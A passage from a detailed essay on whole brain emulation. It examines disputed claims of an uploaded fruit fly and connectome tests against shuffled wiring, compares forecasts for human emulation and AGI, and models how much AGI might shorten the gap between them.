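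This method needs a known task to train on. Motion detection is an obvious one for these cells, but nobody could write down a task that would recover one person's memories. Lappalainen and colleagues also pieced their map together from separate reconstructions and assumed that the same circuit repeats across the eye, so their model represents a typical fly.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems connected existing models of the fly's brain to a virtual body called NeuroMechFly. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a four-step loop.

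1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model built by Shiu and colleagues runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon's team picked by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One called oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 set turning, and others trigger cleaning. MN9 triggers feeding.
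4. Controllers that were already trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's team also set by hand how strongly each neuron affected the movements. They added the visual model but described its activity as somewhat "decorative", because it had little influence on what the fly did.

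In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, made a much stronger claim, calling the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He acknowledged that Eon could not trace the actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. He also acknowledged that the model could not form long-term memories because its synapses never change.

Andregg did not say what the 91% measured. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, pointed out that Eon's technical post did not explain it either, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The figure probably comes from the 2024 brain model, where 91% of 164 predictions agreed with laboratory experiments, mostly about which neurons affect feeding. Philip Shiu, who led that work, is now Eon's head of engineering, and Andregg credited the model in the same announcement.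 If that is the source, the 91% does not show how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's, because the 2024 model had no body.

*The first multi-behavior brain upload*, Human Progress' repost of the announcement by Eon's co-founder, gives the earlier model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour as 95%. That figure may refer to the 101 correct answers out of 106.

### The dispute over the upload claim

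The main objection to Eon's claim is that the body's controllers could already make it walk, clean itself and feed without any brain model. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a few lines of code that made the fly clean itself if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk forward.

Earlier virtual flies support this. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes the simulated vision and smell that NeuroMechFly had before Eon used it. NeuroMechFly's developers had also published a video of similar behaviour produced without using a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies, controlled by an artificial network trained to imitate real flies.

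Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's controllers could hide errors in the brain model's output, because they would turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. Other researchers could have tested the brain model's contribution by replacing it with a random network, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published the brain model's code without the code connecting it to the body.

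Andregg stood by the claim, telling The Verge that there were different levels of upload. He conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica and that people would want a much better upload for themselves. Shiu was more cautious. He told The Transmitter that he might prefer to call it "a digital twin or an embodied model".

Andregg is right that success comes in degrees, as it does in Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for human emulation. But *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that if Eon's fly counts as a partial upload, so do the 2024 brain model and any other brain model that uses anatomical wiring. The demonstration also can't show what level Eon reached, because the behaviour might have looked the same with a much worse brain model, or with none. Eon did show that a connectome-based brain model can run in a continuous loop with a simulated body, which is useful engineering.

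### The worm that walked like a fly

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues posted a preprint about a "digital sphinx", a virtual animal with a worm's brain and a fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they posted it in response to Eon.

The team fed signals from the fly's body into a model of the worm's 302 neurons, then trained an artificial network, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The resulting hybrid, the sphinx, walked like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for six-legged walking. The trained network had learned to control the legs, using the worm's brain as little more than a source of varied signals.

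The sphinx shows that realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is right, though it is not an exact parallel to Eon's fly. Eon used a fly's brain and picked neurons whose roles experimenters had studied, while Brunton's team used a worm's brain and assigned the body's signals to its sensory neurons at random. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour.

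### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported a much better test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a model of 172,433 cells from the BANC map, kept the neuron settings from the 2024 brain model, and put it in the NeuroMechFly body without training it. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory signals, and another turned leg motor neuron activity into steps. The virtual flies had to find 32 odour sources behind obstacles in nine arenas.

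| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired brain, with each neuron keeping its number of connections and their signs | 18% |
| Real wiring with the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The rewired fly had the same body and rules, so neither can explain the difference between 95% and 18%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a fly's wiring map contains much of what a model needs to produce a useful behaviour. But the fixed rule produced the walking pattern, so the experiment tested how the brain steers more than how it moves the legs.

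The researchers also tested 15 pathways with known roles against criteria they had written down beforehand, and only seven met every criterion. One failure involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. In real flies it connects to a jump motor neuron partly through an electrical junction. The map doesn't show this junction, and the signal got through only after the researchers added the connection by hand. Another neuron, DNa02, turns a real fly towards the side where the neuron is active, but it turned the virtual fly the other way.

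The model's response to smell also needed correcting. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In the model it activated 68%, and the activity continued after the input stopped. The researchers got a realistic response only after reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its mapped strength. They could make this correction because other scientists had already measured the response in living flies, but nobody has such measurements for most circuits in a human brain.

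Other comparisons with shuffled wiring have given mixed results. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compared the wiring of a fly larva's 3,013 neurons with 1,000 rewired versions. The exact wiring affected where signals went, but the network's overall response depended largely on the number and strength of each neuron's connections. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) notes that in trained networks, the apparent advantages of real wiring largely disappeared when it was compared with rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of connections. This calls for caution about projects such as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which built a fly's wiring into a controller and trained it to move a virtual body.

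The result can even depend on details that nobody has measured. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), real wiring learned better than shuffled wiring in a simple model of the mushroom body. When the researchers matched the mix of active cells to imaging data, the model with real wiring learned under only 1 of 120 settings, while two shuffled versions learned under 34% and 28% of settings. They concluded that their model was missing something, not that the fly's wiring is bad for learning.

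### The mouse

No mouse model has got as far as the fly models. The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex is a simulation, and the MICrONS map of part of that region covers only about 0.2% of the brain. The McGovern Institute cites an estimate that a map of the whole mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, although Eon hopes to emulate a mouse much sooner.

Success with flies may not carry over to mice. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and strongly shapes what each circuit does, while in the mammalian cortex much more depends on learning. Using standard settings for every neuron might therefore work better in a fly than in a mouse or a person.

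### What would count as uploading an animal

A convincing test would be one that a script, a trained body or a shuffled brain would fail. A simple first test is to put the virtual animal in situations its makers did not prepare it for. An uploaded fly should cope with them about as well as a real fly does, and make similar mistakes. After the male fly map came out in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. According to Mineault, the creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had been overtrained on one song and could not play others.

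Researchers can also make the same change to the model and the animal's brain, such as silencing one type of neuron, and compare how each responds. The 2024 brain model passed many tests of this kind for feeding and cleaning, which is better evidence than Eon's video. An upload would have to pass such tests across the whole brain, including where neuropeptides and electrical connections matter.

Another check is to look for known internal signals. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly shows the same compass activity and the same changes between internal states as a living fly. A script that only produces the right movements would fail this test. But models of the compass circuit alone already reproduce this signal, so the signal would need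 to appear in a model of the whole brain while the fly moves around.

Learning is probably the most important test for uploading. Minnick and colleagues got their virtual fly to avoid an odour it used to approach, by weakening certain synapses when a dopamine signal arrived. This shows that a model built from a connectome can learn something new when researchers supply the learning rule, but not that the model kept anything the original fly had learned.

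To test that, researchers could train one living fly to avoid an odour and another to approach it, scan both brains, and see whether each model behaves like the fly it came from. Nobody has done this. The scans would have to show how learning had changed the synapses, and mapping errors would have to be smaller than the differences between the two flies. Those errors may still be too large. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that, in the compass circuit, differences between reconstructions can be about as large as differences between individual flies.

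## Forecasts: when each technology will arrive

Most forecasters expect AGI to arrive before brain emulation. Recent estimates for AGI range from 2027 to the late 2040s, while the main statistical model discussed below puts the first human brain emulation in the 2060s. These forecasts suggest a gap of roughly 25 to 50 years if AGI arrives around 2028 and does not speed up brain research. The emulation dates are less reliable than the AGI dates because they depend heavily on one researcher's guesses from 2014.

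### How Sandberg's model works

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014), who had published an engineering review with Bostrom six years earlier, tried to estimate when brain emulation would arrive. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, choosing six inputs at random in each.

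1. The level of detail an emulation needs. The choices centre on the levels that the 2008 workshop favoured, with a spread of about one level. The level determines how many calculations per second the emulation requires, *C*.
2. The budget for computing, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. The future price of computing. *M*(*t*) is the computing power that one dollar buys in year *t*. It follows an S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of historical data, so it rises quickly and then levels off.
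4. The year in which serious work on scanning begins, at some point in the 30 years after 2014.
5. The time from that start to a successful scan, which averages about ten years with a standard deviation of ten.
6. The time from the same start until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model. This varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The hardware is ready in the first year *H* when *M*(*t*) × *B* ≥ *C*. If scanning is ready in year *S* and the neuroscience in year *N*, the first emulation arrives in year

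*W* = max(*H*, *S*, *N*).

Suppose a project can afford enough computing by 2045. Serious work on scanning and on interpreting the scans begins in 2030. Scanning succeeds after 12 years, in 2042, but neuroscientists need 30 years to learn how to interpret the scans. The emulation therefore arrives in 2060, and faster computers would not have made it arrive sooner.

In the latest version of the model, the median date is 2064. A quarter of the successful scenarios finish before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% finish before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

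All these dates apply only if emulation arrives. Sandberg assumed that scientists can work out how to interpret scans, and he did not estimate the chance that they can't. Even with that assumption, computing never became cheap enough in 20% of his scenarios, and he left those out of the median. Counting them as failures moves the median from 2064 to the early 2070s.

### Why the model has several dates

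The two medians people quote for Sandberg, 2059 and 2064, both come from this model, not from the 2008 review. He used one set of historical computing prices in versions 1.0 and 1.1 and another in version 1.2. He also tried a curve that never levels off.

| Assumption about computing | Median date | Middle half of successful scenarios | Arrival before 2040 | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
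| Older price data, levelling off (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 10% | 51% |
| Newer price data, levelling off (version 1.2) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 2.4% | 20% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Not given | Never happens |

The last column matters more than the five-year difference between the first two medians. With the older data, emulation never arrives in just over half of the scenarios, so its median of 2059 describes only the minority in which it does.

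Those failures happen because the model assumes that the price of computing will never fall below a fixed level. This is hard to believe, because the price would have to stop falling while a computer was still far more expensive to run than a human brain. The brain does the necessary processing on about 20 watts, so we know that this is physically possible. The model also caps the budget at $1 billion, however rich the world becomes. Sandberg acknowledged that the price floor was a pessimistic assumption, since a rich enough civilisation could pay for vast amounts of computing.

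Without the floor, hardware eventually becomes good enough in every scenario, but the median date is delayed to 2115. This is because a simple exponential curve follows the slow average improvement across the whole historical record and misses the faster progress after 2000. The objection to the floor is therefore a good reason to doubt the model's high failure rates, but not a reason to expect emulation sooner.

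The data barely constrain the long-run price of computing. In version 1.2, the 90% range for how much computing power a dollar will buy in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg wrote that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses.

### What has changed since 2014

Some of the model's assumptions now look too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Hardware was the most common cause of delay in version 1.2, but Zanichelli and colleagues think a fairly detailed human model could run on something close to an existing computing cluster. If they are right, hardware will delay fewer projects than Sandberg expected. His scenarios tended to finish earlier when scanning or neuroscience came last, so this change alone would make the median date earlier.

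Sandberg also left memory out of the model, although it has since become the harder hardware problem.

A bigger omission is the cost of the scan. The model includes a limit on what a project can spend on computers but treats scanning a brain as free, which Sandberg listed as something to improve. Electron microscopes for one human brain would cost at least $15 billion, 15 times the largest computing budget in the model, and tracing the neurons could cost much more. In many scenarios, the money for scanning might therefore arrive last.

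Sandberg's model also starts with a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort to scan whole human brains. Some of his scenarios begin that effort before 2026, which did not happen. If a project on that scale started in 2030 and took his average of ten years, it would finish scanning in about 2040.

It is hard to tell whether an updated model would have an earlier or later median, because cheaper computing would move it earlier, while the cost of scanning and the late start would move it later. I would take 2064 to mean only some time in the second half of the century, if research continues roughly as it has.

 

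### Scanning and neuroscience run on different clocks

The length of the scanning stage depends mostly on how many microscopes someone will pay for. At the speed of LICONN, an expansion microscopy experiment, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres in a year, and a whole human brain would take about a million microscope-years. With optics fifty times as fast, it would take 20,000 microscope-years, a large industrial project that 2,000 microscopes could finish in ten years or 20,000 in one.

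Nobody can do the same arithmetic for the neuroscience. The rules by which synapses change over days and weeks are hard even to observe, because scanning destroys the tissue and researchers can't image the same synapses a week later.

One approach would be to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and measure how they change. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million, which is small next to the cost of scanning, while a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs, or whether neurons in a dish change the same way as neurons in a brain.

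An emulation with the right wiring but slight errors in these learning rules might recognise its family and talk normally on the first day, then drift away from the original's personality over the following months. In people, too, learning can be impaired without any rewiring of the brain, since lack of sleep and sedatives such as benzodiazepines both disrupt the formation of new memories. A forecast for the first running emulation may therefore be many years too early for reliable uploading.

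Researchers would also have to do some of the work in sequence. Before destroying a person's brain, they would want to know that their method works on a mouse, and probably on a larger animal too. The McGovern Institute estimates that a mouse connectome will take 10 to 15 years, which would put the map alone between about 2036 and 2041. Unless funding rises sharply, a faithful human emulation before 2040 is therefore very unlikely. This conclusion agrees with Sandberg's model but does not depend on his assumptions about computing.

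### Eon's much earlier dates

Eon Systems, the company behind the disputed fly upload, is aiming for a mouse emulation within two years. Its co-founder has suggested that people could be emulated in 5 to 10 years. Counting from 2026, that would mean a mouse by 2028 and a person between 2031 and 2036.

The mouse target is very difficult to reconcile with the work required. Imaging one mouse brain would take one of the fastest electron microscopes about 80 years, so finishing in two years would require 40 of them running from the first day and leave no time for tracing, modelling or testing. At the price per neuron of recent zebrafish projects, the map would cost about $7 billion. A human brain scan, estimated to need 30,000 electron microscopes over ten years, would need 60,000 to finish in five.

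Eon could meet its dates by using a looser standard, as it did with the fly. A mouse model built the same way might appear by 2028, but that would not show that human uploading was a few years away. A company raising money and recruiting staff also has reasons to announce ambitious dates, so its dates are better read as goals than forecasts.

### What experts on digital minds expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems that have subjective experience. The respondents included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 academics such as philosophers and cognitive scientists, and seven professional forecasters.

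One question asked what kind of system the first digital mind would be. Respondents divided 100% between the possible answers.

| First digital mind | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning system | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation | 15% | 18.0% |
| Another kind, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 10% | 12.2% |
| None will ever exist | 20% | 24.5% |

Respondents ranked brain simulations low because of doubts about timing. Several pointed to the difficulty of scanning and to the much larger investment in machine learning. One mentioned that part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, had failed to meet its ambitious goals. Doubts about consciousness were not the reason, since respondents gave brain simulations a median 88% chance of being capable of experience in principle, against 70% for machine learning systems.

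Respondents also gave a median 27.5% chance that the first digital minds would come before AGI, defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. This is a forecast about digital minds, so it is not the chance of uploading before AGI. A conscious chatbot would count as a digital mind, and most respondents thought something of that general kind would come first. An emulation that behaved exactly like a person but had no experiences would not count. The brain simulation category also includes animal brains, although the survey excluded minds with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human.

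The answers do allow a rough estimate of something closer to uploading, the chance that the first digital mind will be a brain simulation and will arrive before AGI. Excluding the average probability that digital minds never exist, brain simulations account for about 23% of the rest. The average answer for digital minds arriving before AGI was 30.7%. If the type of mind had nothing to do with its timing, the combined chance would be about 7%. Respondents' views probably imply a lower figure, because they expected brain simulations to come late.

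Even that 7% may be unreliable because, as Caviola and Saad warned, their sample probably included too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Opinions also varied a lot by profession. The seven forecasters gave a median 15% chance of any digital mind by 2040, while the AI specialists gave 50%. The answers on AGI seem to have clustered near zero and near 50%, so the median of 27.5% describes neither group well.

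### When AGI will arrive

AGI forecasts have moved much faster than emulation forecasts. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

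Three months later, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds sharply. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

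They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. An AI company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone is narrower than AGI. They also forecast a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is closer to the sense of AGI used here.

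The group tried several methods. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The runs of the group's full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from one company and the methods share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The group published quickly, described part of the analysis as highly preliminary and acknowledged that the modelling might contain mistakes.

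Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical.

Some forecasts still put AGI later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but that was already 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey.

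The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later than their date for machines that could outperform people at every task. The time businesses would need to adopt the machines hardly seems enough to explain the difference. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, and that the field has few resolved forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against.

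The recent record favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

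This is good evidence about near-term progress on measurable tasks but weaker evidence about AGI, since the last few abilities that AI lacks may be the hardest to achieve. Still, anyone who defends a date in the late 2040s now has to explain why progress will slow greatly. For estimating the gap, around 2028 is a reasonable early case, 2035 a middle one and 2047 a late one.

### How long the gap would be

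The table shows the number of years from each of these three AGI dates to the dates for the first human emulation, assuming that AGI does not change the pace of emulation research.

| First human emulation | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 (the later end of Eon's range) | 8 years | 1 year | Emulation comes 11 years earlier |
| 2053 (Sandberg's lower quartile) | 25 years | 18 years | 6 years |
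| 2064 (Sandberg's median) | 36 years | 29 years | 17 years |
| 2080 (Sandberg's upper quartile) | 52 years | 45 years | 33 years |
| 2115 (steady exponential computing growth) | 87 years | 80 years | 68 years |

If AGI arrives in 2028, the first emulation follows 25 to 52 years later in the middle half of Sandberg's successful scenarios. Someone who is 40 when AGI arrives would then be 65 to 92. The first emulation might be of little use to them. In scenarios where hardware arrives last, running one emulation initially costs between $1 million and $1 billion, and Sandberg's model doesn't include the years needed to make uploading reliable or widely available. Adding the purely illustrative 20 years used earlier would extend the gap to 45 to 72 years.

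How the gap ends could depend on which technology arrives last. If computing power comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, so people will have plenty of warning that human emulation is coming. If neuroscience comes last, Sandberg pointed out that a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of apparent failure. By then computers might be so cheap that a million dollars would pay for thousands of emulations, or in extreme scenarios billions. Uploading could then spread quickly if scanning were also cheap.

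The model also allows a rough estimate of how likely emulation is to come before AGI. With failed scenarios included, the chance of a human emulation before 2040 is about 2% in version 1.2 and 5% with the older data. If AGI arrives before 2040 and the two dates are independent, the chance that emulation comes first can't be higher than these figures. If AGI takes until 2047, the figure from the older data rises to about 12%. A long delay to AGI, whether from technical trouble or a deliberate halt, is therefore the most plausible way for uploading to come first.

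The two dates are related. Cheaper computing would help both technologies, and a war or economic collapse could delay both. The largest connection is that AGI might do the neuroscience itself, in which case earlier AGI would also mean earlier uploading, and every figure in the table would be too high.

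## Projections: whether AGI would speed up brain emulation

AGI could shorten the gap by doing much of the remaining neuroscience. How much it would help depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for chemicals to soak into tissue, neurons to mature, or an animal to show what it has learned. If AGI arrives within a few years and people direct it at emulation, a gap of roughly 5 to 20 years seems more likely than the 25 to 52 years that the baseline forecasts imply. A gap of one year would require almost everything to work the first time.

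### The argument for a short gap

Dario Amodei, who worked in neuroscience before running the AI company Anthropic, made a well-known version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guessed that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, designing experiments and directing robots or human technicians to carry them out.

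Amodei's main reason is that a few new tools and techniques, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive most progress in biology. Scientists could often have made these discoveries much sooner. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue them all at once. Amodei thinks the same applies to neuroscience, where expansion microscopy is one of these tools. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

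Yet Amodei left uploading out of his forecast. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles probably put it more than 5 to 10 years after powerful AI. If AI sped up every step tenfold, a delay that long would imply over 100 years of work at the normal pace. Alternatively, some steps might speed up much less than tenfold.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more broadly that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In its model, a 600-fold increase in research effort over ten years would be enough, even after accounting for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones are used up and for diminishing returns when more researchers work at the same time. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after AI matches human researchers. Over a decade, that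 is about a ten-million-fold increase, which corresponds to more than 300 years of progress in the model.

This calculation treats research as pure thought. Forethought acknowledges that experiments and equipment would slow progress, and allows for this by assuming that a century of progress would take ten times as much extra research effort. It also argues that AIs could plan each experiment extremely carefully, replace some experiments with simulations and use robots to run more of the rest. It adds that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine.

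The reply about averages doesn't work for emulation because, as in Sandberg's model, emulation can't arrive until the last requirement is met. No amount of progress in mathematics would make up for not knowing how synapses change when a person learns.

### Which steps AGI could shorten

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates work that advanced AI would make nearly free from work that takes physical time. The table's times for tissue and neurons come from that analysis.

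| Step | What takes the time | What AGI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading neurons | Judgements about images | Nearly all of it |
| Designing experiments and fitting models | Thought and computing | Nearly all of it, given good data |
| Building microscopes | Factories and parts | Design simpler instruments and run robots |
| Preparing tissue | 4 to 5 days for each cubic millimetre | Process many blocks at once |
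| Imaging | Microscope time | Run more microscopes at once |
| Measuring how neurons learn | 1 to 3 months for lab-grown neurons to mature | Choose better experiments, or simulate some |
| Testing on animals | Months or years of behaviour | Avoid some failed attempts |
| Human trials | Consent, approval and follow-up | Prepare the paperwork |

More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but scanning a human brain in one year would take many thousands of them, and manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. Forethought expects robots eventually to build factories and more robots, which would remove this limit, but it expects this expansion to start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first robots.

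Steps that have to happen in order, such as testing the method on animals before trying it on a person, are harder to shorten. If a scan misses a molecule that turns out to matter, researchers can't go back and look for it, so they would have to start again with another brain.

AI might replace some experiments on neurons by simulating the molecules in a synapse. With present methods, each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms could close that gap, but researchers would still need some real measurements to check the simulations.

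Checking how an emulation changes over the years would also be slow. The LessWrong analysis estimates that, with current connections between chips, an emulation could run at up to about five times real time, so simulating five years of its life would take at least a year. Comparing its changes with those in living people would take the full five years, unless researchers already had suitable records.

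Human trials raise a different problem. Scientists could make the first emulation from a brain that someone donated after dying naturally, but a trial of uploading for living patients would destroy their brains. Even for ordinary research, ethics approval takes an average of 50 to 138 days, according to Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*

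Amodei points out that regulators can move faster when a treatment clearly works, as when they approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. The benefit of uploading would be much harder to show, because researchers have no agreed test of whether a copy is faithful, and some people would regard uploading as death even if the copy were perfect.

### A formula for the gap

A simple formula shows how these limits affect the gap. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions rather than measurements. Let

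- *R* be the years of work left at today's pace,
- *t* be the years until AGI,
- *s* be the share of the remaining work that AGI cannot speed up, and
- *k* be the factor by which AGI speeds up the rest.

When AGI arrives, *R* − *t* years of work remain. AGI leaves a share *s* of that time unchanged and divides the rest by *k*, so

gap = (*R* − *t*)[*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*].

Suppose *R* = 40, which would put the first emulation in about 2066 without AGI, close to Sandberg's median. If AGI arrives in three years, 37 years of work remain. With *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, the part that AGI cannot speed up takes 7.4 years, and the other 29.6 years of work shrink to about 3. The gap is about 10.4 years.

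| Share AGI cannot speed up (*s*) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | No limit on *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.4 years | 5.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.2 | 22.2 years | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 0.5 | 27.8 years | 20.4 years | 18.7 years | 18.5 years |

Once *k* is large, *s* affects the gap much more than *k* does. With *s* = 0.2, making AGI's help ten times as powerful, from *k* = 10 to *k* = 100, saves less than three years. Reducing *s* from 0.2 to 0.05 while *k* stays at 10 saves five years. This is because (1 − *s*)/*k* shrinks towards zero as *k* grows but *s* doesn't change, so the gap can never be shorter than *s*(*R* − *t*). That minimum is more than half of the gap once *k* exceeds (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is 4 when *s* is 0.2 and 19 when *s* is 0.05.

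Under the formula, a later AGI can also shorten the gap while delaying uploading. If AGI arrived in 13 years instead of three, with *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, the gap would fall from 10.4 years to 7.6. But the first emulation would arrive about seven years later, because researchers would have worked an extra decade without AGI.

These figures are for a first emulation. If making uploading reliable and widely available took another 20 years at today's pace, the illustrative figure used earlier, *R* would rise to 60 and the gap to about 16 years. The gap could be even longer, because the added work would include human trials and long follow-up, which AGI could do little to shorten.

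### What the inputs might be

Hebenstreit and colleagues published a similar formula for biomedical research, in which total time equals compressible time divided by a speed-up, plus fixed time. They applied it to a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of laboratory work, including three months of waiting for biological processes. If the thinking were 100 times as fast and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project would take 3.6 months. The three months of waiting, which are fixed, would make up 83% of the total, up from 8%.

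If emulation research had the same mix of tasks, 37 years of work would shrink to 3.7. But the two speed-ups, 100-fold for designing experiments and 25-fold for carrying them out, come from the best results on particular tasks, mostly computational work and high-throughput experiments outside living animals. Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the 100-fold figure was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same of the 25-fold figure. These researchers may have underestimated future AI, but they know how often experiments fail for practical reasons.

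Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that AI available in 2025 speeds up both kinds of work by a factor of about two. With *k* = 2 and *s* = 0.2, the gap would be 22 years, so a gap of under ten years would require AGI to be much more useful in laboratories than the AI of 2025.

The LessWrong analysis suggests a far shorter gap. If AGI arrived tomorrow, it estimates that emulating a person would take about six months at the very optimistic end, and could easily take more than a year. If 37 years of work would otherwise remain, a six-month gap requires *s* to be below 1.4%, even if AI does everything else instantly. The estimate assumes superintelligent AI, about $10 billion in spending and success on the first try. Much of the supporting arithmetic is in appendices written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

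A more cautious schedule might allow two years to build equipment, one to test it on mice, two to test it on monkeys, one to scan a person and one to observe the result. These guesses add up to seven years, which would make *s* about 0.19. Amodei's view that uploading would take more than ten years implies almost the same figure if *R* = 40, *t* = 3 and *k* = 10. This is only a rough check, because he may have thought much more than 40 years of work remained.

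Both *s* and *k* would also change over time. AI would keep improving after AGI arrived, so *k* would probably rise during the gap. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around some limits that are fixed in the short run, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, which would reduce *s*. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which obstacles matter than for predicting a date.

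### AI in the laboratory so far

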